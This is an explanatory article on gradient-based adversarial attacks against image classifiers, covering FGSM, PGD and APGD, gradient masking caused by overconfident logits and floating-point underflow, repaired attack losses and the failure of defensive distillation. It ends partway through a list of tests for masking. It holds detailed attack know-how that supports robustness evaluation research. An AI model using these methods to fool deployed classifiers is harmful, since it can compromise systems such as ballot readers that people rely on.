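# Classifier accuracy and vulnerability to gradient-based adversarial attacks

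## What is claimed about accurate classifiers, and what do the terms mean?

An adversarial attack on a classifier is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes the classifier mislabel it. Most research concerns images, where the change can be too faint for a person to notice. Most attacks find this change by following the gradient of the classifier's loss, which shows which way to change each pixel. These attacks usually fool ordinary neural networks, even those that label unmodified images almost perfectly. But some experiments suggest that very accurate classifiers, especially small ones, have weaker gradients for the attacks to follow, so an attacker needs larger changes and more computing steps.

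An experiment on election ballots shows why this is hard to judge. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell filled ballot bubbles from blank ones in greyscale images of 40 by 50 pixels. A VGG-16 with 14.7 million trainable parameters labelled 100% of the validation images correctly, and a ResNet-20 with 568,000 labelled 99.98% correctly. They then ran APGD, a standard gradient attack, on 1,000 images that each network had labelled correctly. When the attack could shift every pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, VGG-16 still labelled only 13.4% of them correctly. ResNet-20 still labelled all of them correctly, even when the attack could change any pixel by any amount.

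ResNet-20 is much safer by these scores, but its score of 100% against an attacker with no limit must come from a failure of the attack. Such an attacker can paint a filled bubble over a blank one, and ResNet-20 would almost certainly classify the result as filled, as it does other filled bubbles. The score does not show whether ResNet-20 is harder to fool with small changes.

### Logits, confidence and loss

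A classifier takes an input x, such as an image stored as numbers between 0 and 1, and returns one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, written z, and the predicted label is the class with the largest logit. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs for which that label is correct. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

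Suppose a network has three classes (cat, dog and bird) and gives a photograph of a cat the logits 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities come to 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The network's confidence, meaning the probability of the class it predicts, is 0.936. Its logit margin, the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, is 3. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class:

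L = −log p(correct class) = −log 0.936 ≈ 0.066

A second network might give the same photograph the logits 2, 1.9 and 0. It also predicts "cat", but with a confidence of 0.49, a margin of 0.1 and a loss of 0.71. Both predictions count equally towards clean accuracy, but the more confident one has a lower training loss, because cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows, even after the predicted label is correct. Highly accurate networks are therefore often highly confident too, and an effect of confidence can easily be mistaken for an effect of accuracy.

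The input gradient, written ∇ₓL, is the derivative of the loss with respect to the input. It has one number per pixel, and a single backward pass through the network computes all of them. Training uses derivatives with respect to the network's weights, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the input gradient instead. If a two-pixel image has the gradient (0.3, −0.1), brightening the first pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.003, and brightening the second by the same amount lowers it by about 0.001.

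### The attack as an optimisation problem

An attacker wants a wrong label, but a label flips all at once and offers no slope to climb. The loss serves as a smooth substitute. Given an image x with correct label y, the attack looks for a modified image x′ that solves

maximise L(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where ε, epsilon, is the perturbation budget. The attacks in question are white-box attacks, which means that the attacker knows the network's structure and weights.

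The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. An 8-bit image stores brightness as levels from 0 to 255, so an L-infinity budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, lets the attack move every pixel value up or down by at most eight levels. Mahmood and colleagues judged changes of that size imperceptible in the ballot images, but changes began to show at 16/255 and were easy to detect at 32/255. The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it limits the total change rather than the change to each value. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values, and moving each of them by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74. That exceeds an L2 budget of 0.5, but a change of 127 levels to one value is within the budget if the rest stay as they are. Budgets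 in different norms are therefore not interchangeable, and an epsilon is hard to interpret without the norm and the pixel scale.

The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, treated the loss as a straight line near x and derived the best change under an L-infinity budget. This is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

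x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

FGSM moves each pixel by the full budget, up where its gradient is positive and down where it is negative. In the two-pixel example with ε = 8/255, it adds 0.031 to the first pixel, subtracts 0.031 from the second, and raises the loss by roughly 0.031 × (0.3 + 0.1), or 0.013. This increase is small, but the effect grows with the number of pixels. If a linear classifier has n weights of average size m, FGSM shifts its score by εmn, even though no pixel moves by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a very small classifier, a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. A budget of 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%.

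A deep network's loss is not a straight line, so one long step can overshoot or head the wrong way. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its update as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel that differs by more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value. For an L2 budget, the attack divides the gradient by its length instead of taking its sign.

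The number of steps times the step size α must be at least ε, or the attack can't reach part of the allowed range. In one of their tests, Mahmood and colleagues took 20 steps of 0.00155 with a budget of 0.031, which is exactly enough. If the steps are too long, the attack bounces from one side of the range to the other. APGD adjusts α as it runs, so the user doesn't have to choose a step size. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), it reached a higher loss than a PGD variant did at any of seven fixed step sizes between 2ε and ε/100.

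PGD usually starts at a random point inside the budget rather than at x, because the gradient at x may lead to a poor local peak of the loss. A restart repeats the whole attack from a new random point, and the attack succeeds if any run produces a wrong label. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They concluded that other attacks relying on gradients alone would probably not do much better, but this holds only where the gradients are usable.

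The FGSM and PGD updates use only the signs of the gradient's entries, so dividing every entry by a thousand does not change the image either attack produces. A small gradient weakens these attacks only when rounding error has corrupted its signs or when its computed value is exactly zero. In the second case the sign is also zero, and the update leaves the image unchanged.

### What a failed attack shows

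A classifier's true robustness at a given budget is the share of inputs it labels correctly under every change the budget allows. In *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note that computing this share exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method does it efficiently at scale. Researchers instead run an attack and report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still labelled correctly afterwards.

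A successful attack is conclusive, because anyone can feed the modified image to the classifier and see the wrong label. A failed attack shows only that this attack, with this loss and this many steps, found nothing. A stronger attack might succeed, as *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) stresses. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robustness, and the bound can be loose even for a sound attack. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compared PGD with exact calculations on small digit classifiers. PGD found nearly all the adversarial examples close to the original image, but missed many more when the minimum perturbation, the smallest change that causes an error, was almost as large as the budget.

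*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a mean clean accuracy of 87.5% and a mean robust accuracy of 53.4% at 8/255 for 98 networks trained specifically to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Without such training, a network's robust accuracy generally drops close to zero. So when an undefended network scores near 100%, as the ResNet-20 did, either it is accidentally more robust than networks built after years of work on defences, or it was not properly tested. The first explanation is less implausible here because ballot bubbles are far easier to classify than photographs.

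Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients do not lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist. The attack fails, but the examples are still there, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). The term came into use for defences, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) concerns defences whose design makes masking inevitable. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) also allows for unintended masking, where gradients are too small, too noisy or point the wrong way. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree.

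### Four claims and two explanations

The idea that accurate classifiers resist gradient attacks bundles together four statements, and any of them could be true without the others.

1. Accurate classifiers have weaker input gradients. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) found the reverse late in training, when the last few points of accuracy came with considerably larger gradients.
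2. Attacks on accurate classifiers need larger budgets. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) asserted this in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* after tests on eight networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) covered 18 ImageNet networks and came to the opposite conclusion.
3. Attacks on accurate classifiers need more iterations. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet the number can be tiny: *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) gives a median of three PGD steps at a budget of 4/255.
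4. The effect is strongest in small networks. The ballot scores fit this, since ResNet-20 has about a twenty-sixth of VGG-16's parameters, though two networks of different design are thin evidence.

All four leave the cause open. One possible explanation is that an accurate classifier really has learned to keep its decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the two largest logits tie, far from typical images. Its minimum perturbations are then larger, and a PGD attack with a fixed step size needs more steps to reach the boundary. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives an example with two partly quantum classifiers. The one with the wide margin labelled all 60 test samples correctly, while the other mislabelled 15 of them before any attack. FGSM needed a budget of about 0.50 to do as much damage to the first as 0.05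 did to the second. But these budgets come from a one-step attack, so they are only upper limits on the distance to the boundary.

The rival explanation is gradient masking, in which the boundary is just as close but the gradient doesn't give the attack a usable direction for finding it. Masking can occur even without a defence. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found inflated robust accuracy in many conventionally trained networks, in part because a cross-entropy loss close to zero makes the computed gradient unreliable. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, likewise attribute much of the overestimation to rounding and underflow in computer arithmetic.

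Changing the attack or its budget can help distinguish the explanations. If the distance is real, attacks that use a different loss or no gradients should also fail at the same small budgets, and robust accuracy should fall steadily towards zero as the budget grows. If the gradient is masked, robust accuracy should depend heavily on the choice of attack. A better-suited loss should succeed within the budget at which cross-entropy failed, while a larger budget or a thousand extra iterations may not help an attack whose gradient is exactly zero.

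One network can show signs of both. When Mahmood and colleagues replaced the attack's cross-entropy loss with one computed directly from the logits, ResNet-20's robust accuracy under unlimited changes fell from 100% to zero, as expected under masking. But when changes were limited to 32/255, which is still large enough to see plainly, the same attack left 92.1% of the labels correct.

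## Why can a confident classifier leave an attack with almost no gradient?

When a network correctly labels an image with near-total confidence, it gives the correct class a probability just below 1. The input gradient contains the gap between that probability and 1 as a factor, so the gradient is also tiny, even if a small change to the image would flip the label.

### The gradient of the cross-entropy loss

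In terms of the logits, the loss for an image with correct class y is

L = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit zᵢ is pᵢ for a wrong class and p_y − 1 for the correct one. These derivatives form the list p − u, where u is the one-hot label, a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. For the cat photograph with logits 4, 1 and 0, p − u is (−0.064, 0.047, 0.017), so raising the "cat" logit lowers the loss and raising either of the others increases it.

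An attack changes pixels rather than logits, so it also needs the Jacobian J, a table with one row per class and one column per pixel. Each entry is the derivative of one logit with respect to one pixel. The chain rule gives

∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − u)

Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, call p − u the error signal and point out that the gradient vanishes if this signal is close to zero or if the Jacobian propagates it poorly.

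Because the entries of p − u add up to zero, the gradient can also be written as

∇ₓL = Σᵢ≠y pᵢ ∇ₓ(zᵢ − z_y)

Each wrong class contributes to the gradient the direction that closes the gap between its logit and the correct one, weighted by its probability. When the correct class's logit exceeds the runner-up's by a margin m, the runner-up's probability is exp(−m) times that of the correct class, so with K classes the wrong classes' weights add up to at most (K − 1)·exp(−m). Increasing the margin by one divides the runner-up's weight by about 2.7, and increasing it by ten divides it by about 22,000. Larger logits also enlarge the Jacobian, but only in proportion, which is far too slow to offset the exponential drop in the weights.

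### One classifier at three levels of confidence

Take a classifier with two classes whose logit margin is a linear function of the pixels. For a certain image the margin m is 2, and the absolute values of the pixel weights w add up to 40 (their L1 norm). Multiplying both logits by a constant c turns the margin into cm, and the loss and gradient become

L = log(1 + exp(−cm))

∇ₓL = −[c / (1 + exp(cm))] · w

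| c | Logit margin | Loss | Gradient factor c/(1 + exp(cm)) | L1 norm of the gradient | Minimum perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 4.8 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.05 |
| 60 | 120 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵³ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵¹ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴⁹ | 0.05 |

The last column stays the same because multiplying the logits by c doesn't move the decision boundary. An L-infinity change of ε lowers the original margin by at most 40ε, so the margin reaches zero at ε = 2/40 = 0.05, or about 13 of the 255 brightness levels. The scaled margin is c times the original, so it reaches zero at the same ε. Scaling doesn't change any image's predicted label either, so all three versions have the same clean accuracy. But the gradient shrinks by a factor of almost six million from the first row to the second, and in the third row it is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to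 represent.

A small loss gradient is therefore weak evidence that the decision boundary is far away. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* proves that, to a first approximation, an L-infinity attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the L1 norm of the gradient. At c = 10 and ε = 0.05, the predicted rise is 4 × 10⁻⁸, but the actual rise is 0.69 because the attack moves the image onto the boundary, where each class has a probability of one half. The approximation fails because the loss is nearly flat around the original image and steep only near the boundary.

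For images that the classifier gets wrong, the gradient factor instead grows with c. With a margin of −2, it rises from 0.88 at c = 1 to almost exactly 60 at c = 60. A few such images can dominate an average over a test set. This may partly explain why the same paper found larger average gradients late in training, when most correctly classified images may already have had very small ones.

### Confidence without extra accuracy

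Some trained networks have the same problem as the classifier with c = 60. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein tested one such CIFAR-10 network, from a defence that uses neural level sets to control the position of the decision boundary during training. They ran 100 iterations of PGD at a budget of 0.031 after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved little. Dividing the logits was enough to make PGD far more effective, and it didn't change any of the network's labels.

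*Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) plots the gaps between this network's two largest logits, which run into the thousands. The network's clean accuracy was only 81.3%, while two networks with clean accuracy of about 85% had gaps below 10.

Networks with binary weights, each either −1 or +1, can also be more confident than full-precision networks without being more accurate. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) found that one such network had logits about four times larger than comparable full-precision networks, which saturated the softmax and made FGSM fail more often. Gupta and Ajanthan later attacked binary networks on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. A full-precision ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 94.5% and a robust accuracy of zero, while the binary version had a clean accuracy of 93.2% and a robust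 accuracy of 27.0%. With 20 restarts, the binary network's robust accuracy was 17.9%. When they rescaled its logits, a single start was enough to reduce its robust accuracy to zero.

Defensive distillation, an early defence, enlarges the logits as a side effect. It divides a network's logits by a constant T during training and drops the division when the network is in use. The network has learned to compensate for the division, so its logits are then about T times too large. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that defensive distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but that the paper's own attacks still succeeded on every image.

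In all these cases confidence controls the size of the gradient, and accuracy matters only because it tends to rise with confidence. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, tends to lower confidence. Lee and Chandrakasan found that correcting for near-zero losses lowered a small CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy under FGSM by 8.7 points when the network was trained without regularisation and by 4.5 points when it was trained with weight decay.

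### When a small gradient stops an attack

FGSM and L-infinity PGD use only the signs of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic they would produce the same image at c = 1 and c = 60. But computers store numbers with limited precision, which causes two separate failures as the margin grows.

The correct class's term, p_y − 1, is the first to become zero. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so the gap between 1 and the next larger number is 2⁻²³, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. To avoid overflow, software normally subtracts the largest logit from all of them before it computes the softmax. With two classes, the sum of exponentials is then 1 + exp(−m). This sum rounds to exactly 1 if exp(−m) is at most half the gap, which happens once the margin m reaches 24 × log 2, or about 16.6. The computed p_y is then also 1, so p_y − 1 is zero.

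The wrong classes still have nonzero probabilities, because floating-point numbers can be much smaller near zero than the gaps between them are near 1. So the computed gradient becomes

Σᵢ≠y pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ

This incomplete gradient points towards raising the wrong logits but leaves out lowering the correct one. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the wrong logit by 1 and the correct logit by 3. The attack should darken the pixel, but following this gradient would brighten it.

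The effect of losing one term of the gradient depends on how the network splits the margin between its logits. Suppose the classifier with c = 10 has logits 10 and −10, which move by equal amounts in opposite directions. Losing one term then halves the gradient but leaves its signs intact, so FGSM still works. If the logits are instead 20 and a constant 0, the wrong logit has no gradient, so the computed input gradient is exactly zero and FGSM returns the image unchanged.

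At much larger margins the wrong classes' probabilities underflow, meaning that they become too small to store. The smallest 32-bit number with full precision is 2⁻¹²⁶, which exp(−m) reaches at a margin of 87.3. Below it lie the denormal numbers, which have fewer and fewer significant digits. The last of them is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, at a margin of 103.3. Rounding to the nearest number can stretch the limit to 104, while hardware that replaces denormal numbers with zero lowers it to 87. The same calculation gives thresholds for the other common formats:

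| Format | Correct class's term rounds to zero | Wrong class loses full precision | Wrong class underflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 7.6 | 9.7 | 16.6 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 87.3 | 103.3 |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 708.4 | 744.4 |

These margins are for two classes. With more classes, the correct class's term stays nonzero up to a slightly larger margin because several small exponentials add up. But the backward pass also multiplies the error signal by the network's weights, and small weights can make some pixels' gradients zero at smaller margins while others stay nonzero. Mahmood and colleagues note that graphics processors can use the TensorFloat-32 format to speed up convolutions. This format is a separate source of error because it keeps 10 binary digits after the leading one instead of 23, but the researchers traced the zero gradients of their ballot classifiers to the softmax.

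L2 attacks that divide the gradient by its length can fail sooner, because computing the length requires squaring every entry. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers much below 10⁻²³ underflow to zero when squared, so the computed length can be zero at a margin of only about 52. Some L2 attacks skip the division. Gupta and Ajanthan's attack adds a multiple of the raw gradient, so its steps shrink as the gradient does. Their binary ResNet-18 kept 55.7% of its labels under this attack, but only 0.05% after they rescaled the logits.

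Once the gradient is exactly zero, a restart helps only if the random starting point has a much smaller margin. Higher precision raises the thresholds, but a margin in the thousands, as in the level-set network, still makes the gradient underflow to zero in 64-bit arithmetic.

### Repairing the loss

Since the decision boundary is unaffected, an attacker can keep the network as it is and compute the gradient from a different loss. The smallest change is to divide the logits by a temperature T:

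L_T = CE(z / T, y)

Here CE is the cross-entropy computed from the logits in the brackets. With T = 60, the classifier with c = 60 has the same gradient as it had at c = 1. T is hard to choose, because the gradient still vanishes if T is too small. If T is too large, the probabilities become nearly equal, and the gradient points towards all the wrong classes instead of mainly towards the nearest one. Gupta and Ajanthan saw this when they divided the logits of an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a network trained on attacked images, by a fixed T of 10. Its robust accuracy under PGD rose from 48.7% to 61.3%, so the attack had become weaker.

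They proposed two ways to set the scale β = 1/T automatically. The first sets β to the inverse of the mean of the Jacobian's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches signals in different directions. It then limits β so that the correct class's probability stays at least 0.01 below 1. For ten classes, the largest and smallest scaled logits can then differ by at most about 6.8. The second searches for the β at which the input gradient changes fastest as the image changes. With either method, L-infinity PGD reduced robust accuracy from between 9% and 47% to zero on all five of their CIFAR-10 networks with binary weights.

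Gupta and Ajanthan argue that sign-based attacks can only have improved because zero gradient entries became nonzero, which is correct for two classes in exact arithmetic. With ten classes, rescaling also changes the relative weights of the wrong classes, which can reverse the sign of an entry that was never zero.

Another repair keeps the cross-entropy but aims it at the second most likely class, s. The attack now minimises CE(z, s), and its direction is

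∇ₓz_s − Σᵢ pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ ≈ ∇ₓ(z_s − z_y) when p_y ≈ 1

The loss is now large exactly when the network is confident, so the gradient doesn't vanish. Lee and Chandrakasan found that this generally worked better than dividing the logits or aiming at other classes. They applied it to images on which the ordinary attack had failed. To compensate, they gave the ordinary attacks that use random starts an equal number of extra starts. On a 50-layer WideResNet trained on small ImageNet pictures, accuracy fell from 19.8% to 3.4% under FGSM at 4/255, and from 2.0% to 0.4% under PGD. On another of their networks, many of the images on which FGSM had failed had losses below 10⁻⁸, which implies a margin above 18.

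The Carlini-Wagner loss leaves out the softmax altogether. In its untargeted form it is the negative of the logit margin:

CW = maxᵢ≠y zᵢ − z_y

The loss becomes positive exactly when the label flips. In the worked example, its gradient has an L1 norm of 40c, so the gradient grows with confidence. But the loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so its gradient could in principle also underflow if the logits were extremely small.

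Croce and Hein removed this dependence with the difference of logits ratio, or DLR loss. If z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎ and so on are the logits in descending order,

DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

For the cat photograph this is −3/4, and it remains −3/4 if all the logits grow a thousandfold. The loss needs at least three classes. With only two, dividing by the gap between them would always give −1 for a correct label, so Mahmood and colleagues used just the numerator for their ballots. A targeted version, for pushing an image into a chosen class t, has a different denominator so that it can't become constant when t is the third most likely class:

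Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

Croce and Hein ran APGD with each loss on 43 networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks. Average robust accuracy was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the Carlini-Wagner loss and 48.5% with DLR. On individual networks, the Carlini-Wagner loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

Both of these losses ignore most of the logits, which has a cost. Yu and Xu restricted the number of logits that took part in a cross-entropy attack on a ten-class network, and the attack grew weaker as the number fell. They therefore kept every logit and rescaled them at each step. Their loss is called MIFPE, for "minimise the impact of floating-point errors":

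MIFPE = CE(T·z / Δ, y), where Δ = z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎

The attack treats Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient, because otherwise the scaled margin would always equal T and its gradient would be zero. T is the desired margin, not a temperature, and Yu and Xu set it to about 1. In the worked example, the gradient then has an L1 norm of 5.4 for every value of c.

### Relative error and the choice of scale

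Two years later Yu and colleagues looked for a theoretical reason to prefer one value of T. They considered the part of the gradient that closes the gap between the two largest logits. Before the label flips, this part is

(t/Δ) · (1 − p₍₁₎) · ∇ₓ(z₍₂₎ − z₍₁₎)

where t is the scaled margin and p₍₁₎ is the largest probability after scaling. They assumed a worst-case rounding error of fixed size, 2⁻²³ in 32-bit arithmetic, and divided it by the size of this term to get the relative error. The best t is then the one that makes (t/Δ)(1 − p₍₁₎) as large as possible. A small t shrinks the first factor, and a large t shrinks the second exponentially. Setting the derivative to zero gives

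t* = Δ · B(B − 1) / (−S)

where B is the sum of the scaled exponentials exp(t(zⱼ − z₍₁₎)/Δ), and S is the same sum with each term multiplied by zⱼ − z₍₁₎. Both depend on t, so this is an equation to solve rather than an explicit formula. For two classes it reduces to t = 1 + exp(−t), which gives t* ≈ 1.28. This is close to the value of 1 that Yu and Xu had found by experiment.

The best scale changes once the label has flipped. The relevant factor then grows steadily with t, so the scale should be as large as possible without causing underflow:

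t* = max{1, λΔ / (z₍₁₎ − z_y)}

where λ is the underflow threshold, 103.3 for 32-bit numbers. Targeted attacks reverse the pattern. They need the large scale until they reach the chosen class and the moderate one afterwards. T-MIFPE, the resulting loss, recomputes t* before every step.

Assuming a fixed rounding error is reasonable for 1 − p₍₁₎ when the computer calculates it by subtracting a p₍₁₎ close to 1 from 1. It isn't reasonable for the wrong classes' probabilities, because 32-bit arithmetic stores them to about seven significant digits unless they are small enough to be denormal. The theory therefore probably overstates the damage from rounding when margins are moderate.

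One of Yu and Xu's own experiments also suggests that rounding errors were not limiting the attack. They attacked a network with margins below 10 in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, and ordinary PGD gave nearly the same robust accuracy each time. Moving from 32 to 64 bits makes rounding errors about 500 million times smaller, so the attack should have become stronger if these errors had been limiting it.

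A more likely cause is that cross-entropy splits its gradient among several wrong classes. In another network that Yu and Xu tested, the two largest logits differed by less than 1, too little to cause underflow, but MIFPE still lowered the network's robust accuracy from 61.4% to 53.9%. With gaps this small, cross-entropy gives several wrong classes similar weights. Rescaling the logits to a margin of 1 widens the gaps and concentrates the gradient on the nearest wrong class. Gupta and Ajanthan's fixed temperature of 10 narrowed the gaps and weakened the attack.

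### How much the repaired losses gain

Yu and colleagues tested T-MIFPE with 100 iterations of PGD, using the same random seed, momentum and step-size schedule for each of the basic losses. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for five of their CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of about 8/255. The first column names the defence each network comes from. The last column gives each network's lowest figure on RobustBench, from a group of attacks with at least 4,900 iterations in total.

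| Defence | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.15 | 40.12 | 39.77 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 63.18 | 60.51 | 60.60 | 60.10 | 60.09 | 60.04 |
| TRADES | 55.21 | 53.94 | 54.11 | 53.27 | 53.27 | 53.08 |
| MMA training | 47.69 | 48.66 | 48.69 | 47.24 | 47.05 | 39.76 |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75 | 45.81 | 46.89 | 43.57 | 43.57 | 43.21 |

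Cross-entropy failed almost completely only on the level-set network, which has enormous logits. Any of the other losses removed most of the error there, and the simple Carlini-Wagner loss did as well as T-MIFPE. On the other four networks, T-MIFPE improved on cross-entropy by 0.6 to 3.1 points, while Carlini-Wagner and DLR were slightly worse than cross-entropy on two of them.

Choosing the scale by theory, as T-MIFPE does, adds little to MIFPE. In the L-infinity tests on the 15 CIFAR-10 networks, the gain was at most 0.19 percentage points, or 19 images in 10,000. On the two ImageNet networks, T-MIFPE did slightly worse than MIFPE, and an existing attack called GAMA-PGD beat both. Yu and colleagues ran no experiments on targeted attacks, so half of their theory remains untested.

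Changing the loss also has limits against the network from MMA training, a defence meant to enlarge the distance to the decision boundary. The network still classified 47.1% of inputs correctly under T-MIFPE, but only 39.8% under the larger group of attacks. Yu and Xu had already cautioned that floating-point errors are not the only reason gradient attacks overestimate robustness.

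## How can a masked gradient be told from a robust classifier?

A better loss exposes gradient masking only when the original loss causes the masking. Researchers have therefore collected other signs of masking, mostly from defences that looked strong until someone attacked them differently.

### The lesson of defensive distillation

One of the earliest cases of gradient masking was defensive distillation, which divides a network's logits by a temperature T during training but not in use. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained one network this way, then trained a second of the same design, also at temperature T, to reproduce the first's probabilities for each training image. On CIFAR-10, an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount reached its chosen wrong label in 87.9% of attempts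 on an ordinary network and 5.1% on a network distilled at T = 100. Accuracy on clean images changed by at most 1.4 percentage points.

After defensive distillation at T = 100, 7,908 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had a mean gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰, compared with 8 without distillation. Papernot and colleagues concluded that the network had become smoother around each image, so an attacker would need larger changes. But they computed in 32-bit arithmetic, where a number that small is either denormal or zero. The network's confidence had also risen sharply. At T = 20, clean accuracy was 81.39% and average confidence was 81.06%, counting misclassified images as zero, so confidence on correctly classified images must have averaged about 99.6%.

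Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the attack's failure to the size of the logits. The sum of their absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary digit classifier and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. After dividing the logits by T and adjusting the rule for choosing pixels, they could make the distilled network assign 96.4% of digit images to a chosen wrong class by altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. The modified attack also succeeded on 86% of images against an undistilled network, although they had tuned it to the distilled one.

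In their longer paper, Carlini and Wagner trained digit classifiers at temperatures from 1 to 100. The older attack failed more often as the temperature rose, but temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the average distance to the adversarial examples that their own attack found. They also fooled a distilled network with images made on an ordinary one. For every image to transfer, the target class's logit on the ordinary network had to exceed every other logit by about 40, compared with about 20 for transfer between two ordinary networks. Dividing the logits by the temperature made other attacks work again, but FGSM still failed, for reasons that remained unexplained. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), a follow-up to the original work, concedes that attackers can evade the defence and proposes a revised version.

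### Types of masking

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner sorted the gradient masking caused by a defence's design into three types and gave a way to bypass each.

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the network contains a step without a useful derivative, such as rounding, or because the arithmetic is unstable. The attacker runs the network normally but replaces that step with a smooth approximation, often the identity function, when computing the gradient. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA.
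- Stochastic gradients vary because the defence makes random choices whenever it classifies an image. The attacker averages the gradient over many such choices, a method called expectation over transformation.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence passes its input through so many rounds of computation that the gradient becomes unusably small or large. The attacker searches over a different variable, which avoids differentiating through those rounds.

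Nine defences at the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masking, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The zero gradients of an overconfident softmax resemble vanishing gradients, but they count as shattered gradients because they come from numerical instability.

Training can also produce masking that fits none of these types. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images that they had shifted with random noise and then attacked with FGSM. They added label smoothing, which lowers the correct class's target probability and shares the rest among the wrong classes. As they increased the smoothing, robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD rose from zero to about 75%, which they attribute to masking. At 75%, the target for the correct class was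 only 0.25. A network that fits such targets isn't overconfident, so the error signal p − u is far from zero and the masking must have another cause. The masking largely disappeared when they trained with ten attack steps instead of one.

### Five tests of behaviour

Athalye and colleagues also listed five behaviours that suggest masking, and warned that the list might not cover every case. Most of the tests compare two attacks, one of which would do at least as well as the other if both were perfect. If that attack does worse, it has fallen short, but both attacks may have fallen short even when the results come out in the expected order.

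**Robust accuracy should fall as the budget grows.** A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. But Mahmood and colleagues found that APGD did not become steadily more successful against their VGG-16 ballot classifier as epsilon increased.

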